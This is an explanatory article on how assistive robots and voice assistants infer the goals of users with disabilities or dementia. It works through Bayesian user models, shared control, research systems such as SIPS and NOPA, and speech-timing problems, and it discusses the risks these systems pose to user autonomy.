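# Assistive robots and voice assistants that infer their users' goals: safety, trust and autonomy in care

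## The systems, their users and the behaviour they must interpret

Assistive robots and voice assistants help people with everyday tasks that injury, illness or old age has made difficult, such as eating, washing, fetching a drink or remembering medicine. Their users include people with paralysis or tremor, people whose speech is hard to understand, and people with dementia, many of whom live at home with a relative who does most of the caring. Some systems only carry out explicit commands, while others must work out what the person wants from incomplete evidence, such as a push on a joystick, a half-finished sentence or a walk across the kitchen. Engineers call this goal inference or intent inference. It is difficult in care because the evidence often contains mistakes, which are frequently caused by the same disability that creates the need for help.

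### Tea or tablets

In a hypothetical case, a woman with mild dementia gets up in the afternoon and walks towards a kitchen cupboard that holds both her tea and her tablets. A small mobile robot with a camera and a loudspeaker is in the room. It could open the cupboard, switch on the kettle, remind her about the tablets, ask what she wants, or stay where it is. The most helpful choice depends on what she wants, and no sensor records that directly.

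Her *goal* is the outcome she is trying to bring about, whether or not her actions succeed. The robot's software gives each possible goal a probability, for instance 60 per cent for tea and 40 per cent for tablets. These probabilities make up the *system's belief*, which is called the prior before an observation and the posterior after it. The *inferred goal* is the most probable one, here tea. To form a belief from her walk, the software uses a *user model*, a set of assumptions about how she would behave if she wanted tea or if she wanted her tablets, including the errors she might make on the way.

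The *automation level* is how much of an action the machine decides. It is low if the robot opens the cupboard when a user tells it to, and high if the robot decides to make tea and starts the kettle without being asked. *User autonomy* is the user's ability to direct her own life by her own values, with or without help. More automation does not always mean less autonomy. If she cannot reach the shelf, a robot that fetches the tin at her request extends what she can do. If it fetches the tin every time she enters the kitchen, it may take a decision away from her.

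### Five kinds of system

People who cannot use their hands well can steer a robot arm with a joystick, or with a sip-and-puff device, a tube that turns breaths into commands. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review this work. One of their examples is a system that Jain and Argall built for the MICO, an arm with six independent directions of movement. A breath tube offers only a few distinct commands, so steering six directions with it is slow. Jain and Argall's software estimates which object the person is reaching for and contributes more of the motion as that estimate firms up. This is *shared control*, and its commonest formula is a weighted sum:

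command to the arm = (1 − α) × the person's command + α × the robot's command

The robot's share of control, α, ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Farhadi and colleagues explain that designers often let α rise with the software's confidence in the inferred goal, so the robot works against the user most strongly when the software is confident in the wrong goal. Like many papers, theirs calls this arrangement shared autonomy, but "autonomy" here refers to the machine's share of control, not to user autonomy.

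Feeding robots carry food from a plate to the mouth of someone who cannot lift a spoon. NT Robot, a Korean firm, showed a portable one in Seoul in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026). A feeding robot has few possible goals to choose between, but timing each bite is difficult. An open mouth can mean that the person is ready for the next bite or about to speak, and a turned head can mean that she is full or that someone has come into the room.

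Mobile home robots move around and handle objects. Stretch 4, from the Californian company Hello Robot, has a wheeled base, a telescoping arm and a gripper. In company pilots, people with severe mobility impairments have used Stretch robots, controlled from a phone app, to fetch water, close the blinds and feed themselves. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, says in the company's press release that the controls make the robot feel like "an extension of my body". The release is promotional and Evans has worked with the company for some time, but his remark fits the way he uses the robot, because he directs it himself and it has little need to infer his goals.

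A prompting system gives the person the next step in words or pictures and leaves the physical work to them. The University of New Hampshire runs one on a Stretch 4, so a single machine can be more than one kind of system. The prompting software must determine which step the person has reached and whether a pause means they have forgotten the next step, are resting, or do not want to continue.

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa answer spoken requests. ElliQ, a tabletop device from Intuition Robotics with a moving, lamp-like head, also starts conversations and stores what the user has told it. Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old user in the Bronx, says in Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) that if she mentions a sore back, ElliQ brings it up again later. These systems infer a user's goal mostly from speech, so they can get the words wrong before they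 even begin to interpret what the speaker meant.

### Home use in late 2026

The New Hampshire robot works in the home of Brian Marquis, 59, who has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, could not find enough home care workers and wrote to Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the university, for advice on robotic dogs. The couple now have a Stretch 4, which they call Robbie, as part of a pilot funded by the US National Institute on Aging. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports an interview with them on 21 April.

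According to *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, the Los Angeles Times' version of the same Associated Press story, the robot rolls into the living room several times a day. One prompt is "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no." When Brian says yes, an exercise video appears on its screen. Other prompts cover meals, water, medicine and the evening routine, and the washing prompts start only after he enters the bathroom. Brenda says she can now leave him with the robot while she buys groceries.

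The robot infers very little about Brian's goals here. The care protocol sets what it prompts, it brings up washing when he enters the bathroom, and it asks a yes-or-no question to find out what he wants. This is a sensible way to avoid the ambiguity of the tea-or-tablets case, but the robot can only offer help that somebody planned in advance. The evidence for how well it works is a couple's account to a journalist, which includes no count of wrong or missed prompts.

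The pilot is a research project. The robot is on sale for $29,950, but Hello Robot offers it to researchers, developers and engineers, not to families looking for a finished care product. The company's chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, told The Robot Report that robots of this type are "fairly blind and dumb about people today". He was referring to robots that fail to detect a child or a pet behind them, and inferring a person's goal requires much more from the sensors than detecting that someone is there.

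ElliQ is in wider use. New York State's Office for the Aging has given it free of charge to more than 900 older people, and Origo reports that they interact with it 41 times a day on average and that 88 per cent say it has changed their daily lives for the better. Those figures measure use and satisfaction, and a device can score well on both while often misunderstanding what its user meant. The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) announced on 26 October that it was recruiting older adults for a study of ElliQ at home. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News) cites a 2025 systematic review of 41 studies of robots for older people, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety.

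Makers of household humanoids are targeting housework before care. 1X is taking orders for its NEO at $20,000 and promises the first US deliveries in 2026. Its factory is producing robots, but SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the first owners' robots will do only basic chores by themselves. For an unfamiliar task, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot remotely.

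Tau Robotics, which cleans homes in San Francisco by invitation, depends on live human operators. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* (2026) reports that the company has eight robots and has completed nearly 100 cleanings. Figure, another Californian company, came closer to unaided work in September, when its robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never entered, completing 56 per cent of trials. Figure reported these results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the robot is not on sale. In the bed-making trials, the researchers chose the task, so the robot did not have to work it out from a confused or tired person's behaviour, which is the most important difficulty in care.

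The machines now used in homes get much of their information about what users want from a timetable, a direct command or a remote human operator. Software that infers goals from behaviour is still mostly confined to laboratories, and anyone who wants to bring it into a home needs to know what kinds of mistakes people make there.

### Where imperfect behaviour comes from

Suppose a man with a tremor is steering a robot arm towards his cup when his hand jerks the joystick towards the salt. A robot that infers his goal from the joystick could mistake the jerk for a sign that he wants the salt. If his tremor pushes the joystick one way about as often as the other, a little more steering will correct the error. A weak muscle that always pulls the joystick to the left is a worse problem, because longer observation only adds evidence for whatever is on the left.

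A person following a poor plan carries out every movement as intended but has chosen the wrong steps. Suppose a woman who wants a shower walks to the bathroom, finds she has no towel and goes back to the bedroom. An observer who expects efficient behaviour may conclude that she wants to lie down, and become more convinced with each step she takes towards the bed. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents computer puzzles with this structure. In one, an agent heading for a blue gem has to turn back for a second key. In another, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and can then never reach the gem. The paper's software copes with such cases by assuming that the agent plans only part of the way ahead.

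False and forgotten beliefs are harder to spot, because a person can act on them without any visible error. The woman in the kitchen may be going to the cupboard for tablets that she has forgotten she took at noon. If the robot has a record of the noon dose, and its user model includes that dose among the things she remembers, the software will treat tablets as very unlikely and infer that she wants tea. It will make this mistake just as she is about to take a second dose. Watching her for longer does not help much, because her movements look normal, so the user model has to represent what she believes separately from what is true.

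Dysarthria, poor control of the muscles used in speaking, may lead a speech recogniser to turn "tea" into "TV", even when the speaker knew what he wanted and chose the right word. The rest of the system then receives text that makes sense as a request. The text alone gives no sign of the error, unlike a jerk of the joystick, which leaves an odd-looking path.

People also change their minds. If the woman sets out for her tablets, notices the teapot and decides to have tea instead, her first steps were good evidence for a goal she no longer has. Software that treats all her actions as signs of one fixed goal will be slow to infer the new one. The model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use keeps the goal fixed throughout an episode, so it would have to treat her change of mind as a detour. A change of mind and a detour can look identical from across the room. She may turn away from the shelf because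 she no longer wants the tablets or because she needs a glass of water to take them with.

A single act often fits several of these explanations. She may stop reaching for the cupboard door because her hand is shaking, because she has forgotten why she came, or because she has changed her mind. Steadying the door would help in the first case, and a reminder might help in the second. In the third, she may not want help.

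### Why a failed action does not show an unwanted goal

Suppose she takes down the tea tin, cannot open it and puts it back. She may still want tea. An observation counts against a goal only if it is less likely under that goal than under the alternatives. If her grip fails on half of all attempts, whatever she is trying to open, the failure is equally likely whether she wants tea or tablets, so it should not change the system's belief about her goal. Her attempt to open the tin is evidence that she wants tea, since someone looking for tablets has less reason to pick it up. Some earlier methods for recognising plans assume that a person can always achieve the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these methods cannot infer likely goals after an irreversible failure. Children can recognise the goal behind a failed attempt from an early age. Warneken and Tomasello found in 2006 that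 18-month-old infants offered help to adults whose attempts had failed.

In the broader-impact statement of their paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a machine meant to act in people's interest must understand how people routinely fail to achieve their goals, and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". They describe gaps between goals and intentions, and between intentions and actions. They want machines to help people towards the goals they most value "rather than those we appear to be acting towards". They count assistive uses among the most straightforwardly beneficial, such as an assistant or robot that offers help when a person seems to be following a poor plan.

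The same statement warns that even these uses may reduce human autonomy, and asks designers to ensure "the autonomy and willing consent of those being aided". Its greater concern is that governments and security agencies could use mature versions of the technique for surveillance or manipulation. The statement does not test these concerns, and the paper's experiments use simulated puzzles, not people receiving care. But the risk to autonomy follows from the method itself, because software that infers a person's goal despite their mistakes can also treat a deliberate decision as a mistake. Suppose the woman takes out her tablets, then decides to put them back because they make her dizzy. A system that has already inferred that she wants to take them could interpret this refusal as another lapse of memory and prompt her again.

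## How to infer a goal from actions that contain mistakes

Software that infers a person's goal has to consider how likely each goal was before she moved and how likely someone with that goal would be to move as she did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two. The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on a user model that is hard to build, because the model has to specify how often someone who wants tea will act as if she wants tablets.

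### Bayes' rule and the noisily rational user

The designer begins by listing the possible goals, here tea and tablets, and giving each a prior. Suppose the woman has come to the cupboard for tea on seven afternoons out of ten and for tablets on the other three. The priors are then 0.7 and 0.3. After each action the software updates them:

new P(goal) ∝ old P(goal) × P(action | goal)

P(action | goal) is the probability that the user model gives to the action if she has that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The software multiplies P(action | goal) by the prior for each goal, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The posterior after one action becomes the prior for the next.

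A widely used way to calculate P(action | goal) is the *noisily rational* model, also called the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people usually choose the better action and sometimes choose a worse one, and that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The software turns this into a probability by dividing it by the sum of the same expression over every action available to her. The value measures how much an action helps with the goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the negative of the estimated cost of the best plan that starts with the action, so actions that start lower-cost plans are more likely. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so the software can learn nothing about her goal from her actions. If β is very high, the software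 assumes she almost never makes mistakes, and a single wrong step can lead it to practically rule out her real goal.

Suppose the tea stands at the left end of the cupboard and the tablets at the right. While she crosses the kitchen, each step suits both goals equally well, so the belief stays at 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for tablets. At the cupboard she steps right, towards the tablets. A move towards the goal is worth 1 and the other move 0. With β = 2, a woman who wants tablets would step right with probability exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.88, and a woman who wants tea would do so with probability 0.12. The software multiplies 0.3 by 0.88 to get 0.264 for tablets, and 0.7 by 0.12 to get 0.084 for tea. Dividing 0.264 by the total, 0.348, gives a belief of 0.76 that she wants tablets.

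| Assumed β | Chance that she steps towards her goal | Belief in tablets at the start | After one step towards the tablets | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The two rows describe the same woman taking the same steps, and differ only in how competent the software assumes she is. After one step, software that assumes β = 2 infers that she wants tablets, while software that assumes β = 0.5 still infers tea. If she often steps the wrong way, two accidental steps are enough to make the β = 2 software nearly certain that she wants tablets. If she is steadier than β = 0.5 implies, software with that setting gives her steps too little weight and needs seven of them to pass 0.9, compared with two at β = 2.

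Each step towards the tablets multiplies the odds that the user wants the tablets by exp(β), and each step towards the tea divides them by the same amount. One step each way leaves the odds unchanged, so errors from a tremor that is equally strong in both directions tend to cancel out. The model cannot represent errors that favour one direction, such as those caused by the pull of a weak muscle.

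A designer can estimate β by watching the person do tasks whose goal is already known and choosing the value that best predicts her actions. A mistake must be visible in these tasks. Crossing the kitchen reveals nothing about how reliably she chooses between tea and tablets, since every step brings her closer to both. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) automates the choice of tasks by predicting which test environments will reveal most about the parameters of a person's decision-making. The same value of β describes different behaviour in systems that score actions on different scales. If a good step counted for 10 instead of 1, β would have to be 0.2 instead of 2 to describe the same behaviour.

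### A user who plans only a few steps ahead

The noisily rational model treats every mistake as a slip in a single action by a person who knows the best route to her goal. The woman who went to take a shower without a towel made a different kind of mistake, because she had planned only as far as the bathroom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) represent such a person as a *bounded planner*, who plans a short way ahead, acts, and plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

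In this model, each round of planning has a budget, which is the number of situations the person considers before she moves. The software draws the budget at random from a distribution in which middling values are common and very long plans are rare. It then simulates her search for a route, scoring each situation by the effort of reaching it plus a rough estimate of the effort that remains. The search usually explores the situation with the lowest score first. The probability of exploring a situation is proportional to exp(−score ÷ γ), where γ sets how random the search is. This resembles the noisily rational formula, but the randomness affects what she considers rather than how she moves. Once the budget runs out, she follows the partial plan she has.

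*Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, or SIPS, runs this model backwards, from the actions to the goal:

1. The software creates a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a possible goal with a partial plan. All of them start with equal weight.
2. When the person acts, the software checks whether each hypothesis already has a plan for that moment. It runs the planner only for hypotheses whose plan has run out or does not cover the current situation.
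3. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it drops weak ones and copies strong ones. It then tries changes to the survivors. It may substitute a goal that lies close to the person's present position, or return to the moment when a plan and her behaviour diverged and plan again from there.
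5. Its belief in a goal is the share of the total weight that hypotheses with that goal hold.

Step 2 keeps the computation small, because the software never has to work out a complete route to every goal in advance. Step 4 lets the software restore a goal it has discarded. In the towel case, one hypothesis is that she wants a shower and had planned only as far as the bathroom. When that plan runs out, the planner adds a trip to fetch a towel, so her walk back to the bedroom counts much less against the shower.

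Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS against a noisily rational baseline on the puzzles with keys and gems. Eight people watched ten recorded runs, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged at regular intervals which gem the player wanted. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's estimates and 0.51 with the baseline's, even though the baseline had been given the recorded runs beforehand. In the run where the player turns back for a second key, the baseline continued to rate the wrong gem as most likely, because a noisily rational player might undo a step at any time. The comparison was a small pilot, and it measures how closely the software matches human judgements, which can also be wrong.

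In a separate test on simulated players, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases a quarter of the way through the gem puzzles, against 44 per cent for the same baseline. Three quarters of the way through, the baseline led by 80 per cent to 74. The early lead is valuable because an assistant has to help before the person has finished. But in a computer-security puzzle with 20 possible goals, the baseline was more accurate throughout, and SIPS needed an average of 28 seconds of computation per step, which is too slow to help someone in the middle of a task.

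Five people also played the puzzles. Three quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the gem puzzles and 73 per cent of the word puzzles, in which the player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Its accuracy fell sharply when simulated players behaved very erratically. In the gem puzzles it fell from 73 to 53 per cent when the players gave up planning much sooner than the model assumed, and in the word puzzles it fell from 87 to 43 per cent when they judged their progress by a crude rule. Guessing would score 33 per cent in the gem puzzles and 20 per cent in the word puzzles. Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable because highly random behaviour contains little information about goals, but a person with dementia may well behave more like the erratic players than like the volunteers.

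Since 2025, several projects have used language models to write parts of the user model that engineers previously wrote by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model of the person for each new problem and adjusts it as it goes. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model generates short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, and the method uses weighted hypotheses like those in SIPS to find the program that fits best. This suits habits, because a woman who makes tea at four every day may be following a routine, which leaves very little planning for the software to reconstruct. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead uses programs to describe goals, including their subgoals and the order in which a person pursues them.

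### Commands that the user did not intend

A planning model is little use if the software misreads the command itself. A sip-and-puff device typically distinguishes a hard or soft sip and a hard or soft puff, and fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn one into another. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, therefore separate the breath that the user intended from the breath that the sensor measured:

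P(action | measured breath) ∝ P(action) × sum over intended breaths of [P(measured breath | intended breath) × P(intended breath | action)]

The "action" here is a single robot command, such as moving forward or switching to another direction of control. P(action) reflects what the user would sensibly do next. P(intended breath | action) describes how well the user remembers which breath produces which command, and P(measured breath | intended breath) describes how often the measured breath differs from the intended one. Gopinath and colleagues estimated the last two separately for each person. They showed participants a robot movement and asked which breath would produce it. Then they showed them an instruction such as "Soft Puff" and recorded what the sensor registered.

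Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff switches direction. Halfway along a straight path, the sensor registers a hard puff. The software gives moving forward a prior probability of 0.9 and switching 0.1. Calibration has shown that the man's soft puffs register as hard three times in ten, that his hard puffs register correctly nine times in ten, and that he never confuses the two commands. The software multiplies each prior by the chance of a hard reading, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for forward and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for switching. The probability that he meant to go forward is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.09), or 75 per cent, even though the sensor registered the command to switch. The same calibration would handle the muscle that always pulls left, because it would show that a measured "left" from this user is weak evidence that he wants to go left.

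The software intervenes only if the inferred command differs from the measured one and it is confident in the inference. It measures confidence by entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several commands. If the entropy is above a fixed threshold, the software passes on the measured command unchanged. When it intervenes, it either blocks the measured command or replaces it with the inferred one.

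In the experiment, ten people steered a simulated robot along set paths in a total of 360 trials. Replacing commands gave the shortest times and the most completed trials. Participants also reported a lower workload with this method and strongly preferred it. Blocking commands was slower than giving no help, because the robot stayed still until the user worked out the right breath. With either method, successful trials took five changes of control direction, the minimum, whereas unassisted users made up to three times as many.

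These results depend on the set paths. The software had the robot's route, so its prior for each command was unusually good. In a kitchen, the prior would have to come from an inferred goal, and if that goal were wrong, the software could "correct" a command that the user meant. The paper does not report whether any participant had a motor impairment. In its simulations, the benefit shrinks as users become less sure which breath gives which command, so the method could be less useful for someone who also has a poor memory.

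### A user who has forgotten something

For the forgotten noon dose, the software has to infer the woman's goal and her belief together:

P(goal, her belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, her belief) × P(actions | goal, her belief)

Here "her belief" means what she takes to be true, not what the system believes about her. The model predicts her actions from this belief, so an action that makes no sense given the facts can still make sense given what she believes.

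Suppose the robot has a record of the noon dose, and the designer sets the probability that she has forgotten it at 0.4. If she has forgotten, she comes to the cupboard for tablets with probability 0.7, and if she remembers, with probability 0.03. These figures give tablets a prior of about 0.3, as before. With β = 2, one step towards the tablets raises the probability that she wants them and has forgotten the noon dose from 0.28 to 0.71. A second step raises it to 0.90. Software that assumed a perfect memory would start with a probability of 0.03 for tablets. After the first step, this would rise to only 0.19, so the software would still infer tea. After the second step, it would rise to 0.63, but the software could explain her behaviour only as a deliberate second dose.

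Her steps look the same whether or not she remembers the noon dose, so they are evidence only about her goal. The conclusion that she has forgotten comes from the designer's figures of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.03. If her doctor has told her to take an extra tablet that afternoon, the last figure is wrong, and the robot will mistake a sensible decision for a lapse. The dose record may also be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) discusses false beliefs as a case in which user and robot disagree about the state of the world, but the disagreement does not show which of them is mistaken.

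In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) estimate a person's forgetfulness from behaviour instead of assuming a fixed value. Their simulated user sees an object, walks down a corridor while her memory of it decays, and then has to turn towards the matching end of a T-shaped maze. She uses Bayes' rule to work out where to go from what she still remembers, and chooses her actions by the noisily rational formula (with τ in place of β). She can therefore turn the wrong way while acting sensibly on what she remembers.

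The observing software tries several possible rates of forgetting. For each rate, it simulates many versions of what the user might remember, and it gives more weight to the rates and memories that best predict her next action. In simulation, this recovered the true memory limit in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use the estimate to choose between a small reminder and direct advice about where to go. But the software needs accurate knowledge of the maze and of the general way memory fades, and it is given the user's task from the start. To help someone make tea or take tablets, a designer would have to make the software infer the goal as well, and replace the simulated forgetting with something closer to how memory fails in dementia.

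Home robots that reason about false beliefs mostly deal with beliefs about where objects are. The software in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) keeps one map of where things are and another of where the person probably thinks they are. It picks out objects whose positions on the two maps differ by more than a set distance, and a language model selects the ones that matter for the current activity for the robot to mention. In the test tasks of *MindHelper* (2026), the robot stays silent about a false belief until the belief stops the person from making progress. When a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. That rule would fail in the tablets case, because the woman's false belief makes it easier for her to take the second dose, so the robot would stay silent.

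Test sets contain few examples of users with special needs. *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for robots that must infer what people think and want, contains 390 examples of false beliefs and 200 of unstated goals. Only 17 of the 200 involve a person with special needs.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Every calculation so far began with a complete list of goals. If the woman has come for a biscuit but the list contains only tea and tablets, the software will still divide all the probability between those two, and may assign almost all of it to one. A longer list requires more computation, because the software has to simulate plans for every goal on it. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) identifies the need for a full set of goals, and for past actions labelled with their goals, as a central weakness of goal inference.

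One solution is to propose goals as evidence arrives. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) starts from subgoals that tend to occur together. Someone who has boiled a kettle may be about to add tea, so the software proposes "make tea" as a possible goal. It then checks whether a person with that goal would have acted as this one did, a method called inverse planning. In the paper's word puzzle, a player who puts "i" on "nk" seems to be spelling "pink". If the player then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because that move makes the "p" harder to reach.

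They tested the method, an extension of SIPS, with 100 people who guessed words from 16 such sequences. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, its similarity to the human guesses was 0.33 to 0.36. A version that checked every possible word (up to 807) scored 0.31, and one that proposed words without checking them scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The new method's advantage is small, but it achieved about the same accuracy as the exhaustive version while considering far fewer words. The proposals still depend on knowing which subgoals go together, so they may be wrong when someone with dementia boils a kettle and then puts it in the fridge.

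*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same combination of proposals and checks to household help. Its simulated homes contain five kinds of task, such as setting a table or filling a dishwasher, with 661 possible goals in total. A neural network trained on 6,000 simulated episodes compares the room's starting and current states and proposes 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. The software discards a goal if the person does something that its prediction doesn't include, and when no goals remain, the network proposes 20 more.

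The helper acts before it is sure of the whole goal. It scores each possible action by multiplying the probability that the person needs it by the time it would save, then subtracting the effort involved and any disturbance to the home. If the person has picked up two forks but could be setting either of two tables, the helper hands over two plates and lets the person choose the table. In the kitchen, a robot unsure whether the goal was tea or tablets could bring a glass of water only if both goals called for one.

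Puig and colleagues found that NOPA saved more time than every other method they tested except a helper that knew the true goal. Its performance did not change significantly when ten people, instead of a planner, controlled the main character. For care, NOPA's weakness is that a single unexpected movement can make it discard the correct goal, whereas the noisily rational model would only lower that goal's probability. The network may propose the goal again, but a person with a tremor would often cause it to be discarded. The helper also sees the whole home at all times, which no robot camera can do.

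Tianmin Shu, one of NOPA's designers, has since worked with other colleagues on a faster method. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model that accepts images to output several possible goals with a probability for each. No one has to label the training examples with the person's true goal. The model earns a reward instead:

reward = average of log[P(actions | goal) × P(goal)] over the proposed goals, weighted by their probabilities, + the entropy of those probabilities

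The first part rewards goals that explain the actions and were plausible to begin with. The entropy part discourages the model from putting all its probability on one goal too soon. After training, the model produces its probabilities in a single pass, without running a planner. Zhang and colleagues report that in grid puzzles and simulated homes it was faster and more accurate than methods that plan at every step, and that it helped human users in real time.

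This approach still needs a user model. During training, a planner or another language model estimates P(actions | goal), and if that estimate assumes a competent person, the trained model will probably interpret behaviour the same way. With the noisily rational formula, a designer who learns that a user is less reliable can lower β. A trained network has no equivalent setting, so the designer would probably have to retrain it with examples of that kind of user.

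Some robots predict a person's actions without inferring her goals. *Robots That Take Initiative* describes systems that learn a person's routine and predict her next action, minutes or hours ahead, from what she usually does at that time. If she takes tablets at noon every day, such a system can bring them at noon without representing why she wants them. It doesn't need a list of goals, but it can't tell when an action has failed or when a different action would serve the same purpose.

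### Recognising goals with a camera

A camera can supply a robot arm's list of possible goals, because most of them are objects within reach. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) mount the camera on the arm's wrist. An off-the-shelf object detector counts the objects, and a clustering algorithm divides the camera's depth measurements into that many groups. The centre of each group becomes a possible goal. "Zero-shot" means the system needs no demonstrations or training for a new scene, so it can update the list while someone else moves things around the table.

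The software then gives each object a confidence score:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement between the joystick command and the direction of the object + 0.7 × exp(−distance to the object)

Belsare and colleagues' camera-based system uses the highest score to set α, the robot's share in the shared-control formula. They limit α to 0.8 so that the user always keeps some influence over the movement. Eighteen people tried the system on three tabletop tasks. It performed as well as a system given a correct list of objects, and it required less effort from the user than steering without help. When the list was incomplete or wrong, the camera-based system took less time and effort than the one using the list, and most participants preferred it.

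The confidence score is simpler than Bayes' rule. It has no prior and no β, so it doesn't account for what this user usually wants or how reliably she steers. It also gives most of the weight to distance, so if a tremor carries the gripper close to the salt, the score for salt rises even while she pushes the joystick towards the cup. Belsare and colleagues assume that the detector counts the objects correctly, and they gave the robot the places where users could put things down. The camera can show a tea tin and a tablet box on the shelf, but not that the user took her tablets at noon.

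Later systems use larger models that combine images with language. *Casper* (2025) uses them to infer a wider range of intentions when a person controls an assistive robot remotely. *I See What You Want* (2026) infers the operator's intention at more than one level from the visual history of the session. Such models can recognise objects and activities that no engineer listed. Farhadi and colleagues warn that learned methods in general are hard to inspect and perform poorly on intentions outside their training data, a particular concern when a user's movements are unusual because of a disability.

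In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user states the goal aloud. A model trained on images, language and robot movements moves the arm most of the way, and the system asks the user to steer when the gripper is about to touch something, because such models tend to fail then. Song and colleagues report that this approach succeeds more often than the robot working alone and takes less physical and mental effort than full manual control. The system doesn't have to infer the goal from unsteady joystick movements, but it does have to interpret the user's words correctly.

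## How to get from a spoken request to the user's goal

A spoken request is better evidence of a user's goal than her movements, but a voice assistant still has to infer the goal because it receives only sound. It usually works in five steps: it decides when she has finished speaking, converts the speech to text, classifies the request, fills in missing details and acts. If each step passes on only its best guess, later steps treat an early mistake as something she said.

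Suppose the woman in the kitchen says, "Remind me to take my … tablets after tea", pausing to find the word.

| Step | What the software has to decide | How it can lose her goal |
|---|---|---|
| End of speech | Has she finished? | It stops listening at the pause and keeps only "Remind me to take my" |
| Transcription | Which words did she say? | "After tea" becomes "after three" |
| Classification | What kind of request is this? | It stores the sentence as a note and sets no alarm |
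| Missing details | Which tablets, and when? | She means her evening meal, and it assumes a cup of tea |
| Action | Should it do this now? | It sets the reminder although she has already taken today's dose |

### Why an assistant interrupts

Many assistants start listening only after a wake word such as "Alexa", so a request can fail if the user has trouble saying it. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) excluded two people with dementia from their analysis because both struggled to say the wake word and produced very few usable recordings. The researchers suggest also offering a button. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* describes another workaround, IntraVox, in which a small computer receives data from motion, light, sound and temperature sensors and can send messages to an Alexa device.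 The user no longer has to say the wake word, but she may not have made a request either, so the system has to infer her goal from the sensor data.

Voice assistants often treat a short silence as the end of a request, which can cut off users who have only paused. Addlesee and Eshghi (2024) explain in *You have interrupted me again!* that in conversation, pauses within a sentence are longer on average than the gaps between speakers, so no single length of silence can separate the two. Making the assistant wait longer would reduce interruptions but delay every reply.

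According to *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025), people often start to reply within 200 milliseconds of the end of the other person's turn, although putting a reply together should take at least 600 milliseconds. They must therefore predict the ending while the other person is still talking, rather than rely on silence alone.

People with dementia pause more often and for longer than other speakers. Addlesee and Eshghi add that mid-sentence pauses usually come before names, because names are hard to retrieve. An assistant that interrupts such a pause therefore tends to miss the word that identifies what the person wants.

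The simplest remedy is to wait longer. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a voice agent that interviewed 30 people with suspected dementia about their symptoms. It allowed up to 5 seconds of silence before it spoke, and 10 seconds after questions that needed a detailed answer. One participant wrote, "I appreciate she doesn't interrupt and gave us time to talk." Such long waits suit an interview about someone's memory, but they would be irritating after "turn off the light" and dangerous if a user was telling a robot arm to stop.

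Addlesee and Eshghi propose *incremental clarification*, in which the assistant asks only for the part it missed. If it hears "Remind me to take my", it might ask, "To take your what?" When the user says "tablets", the assistant adds the word to the unfinished sentence, so the user doesn't have to start again.

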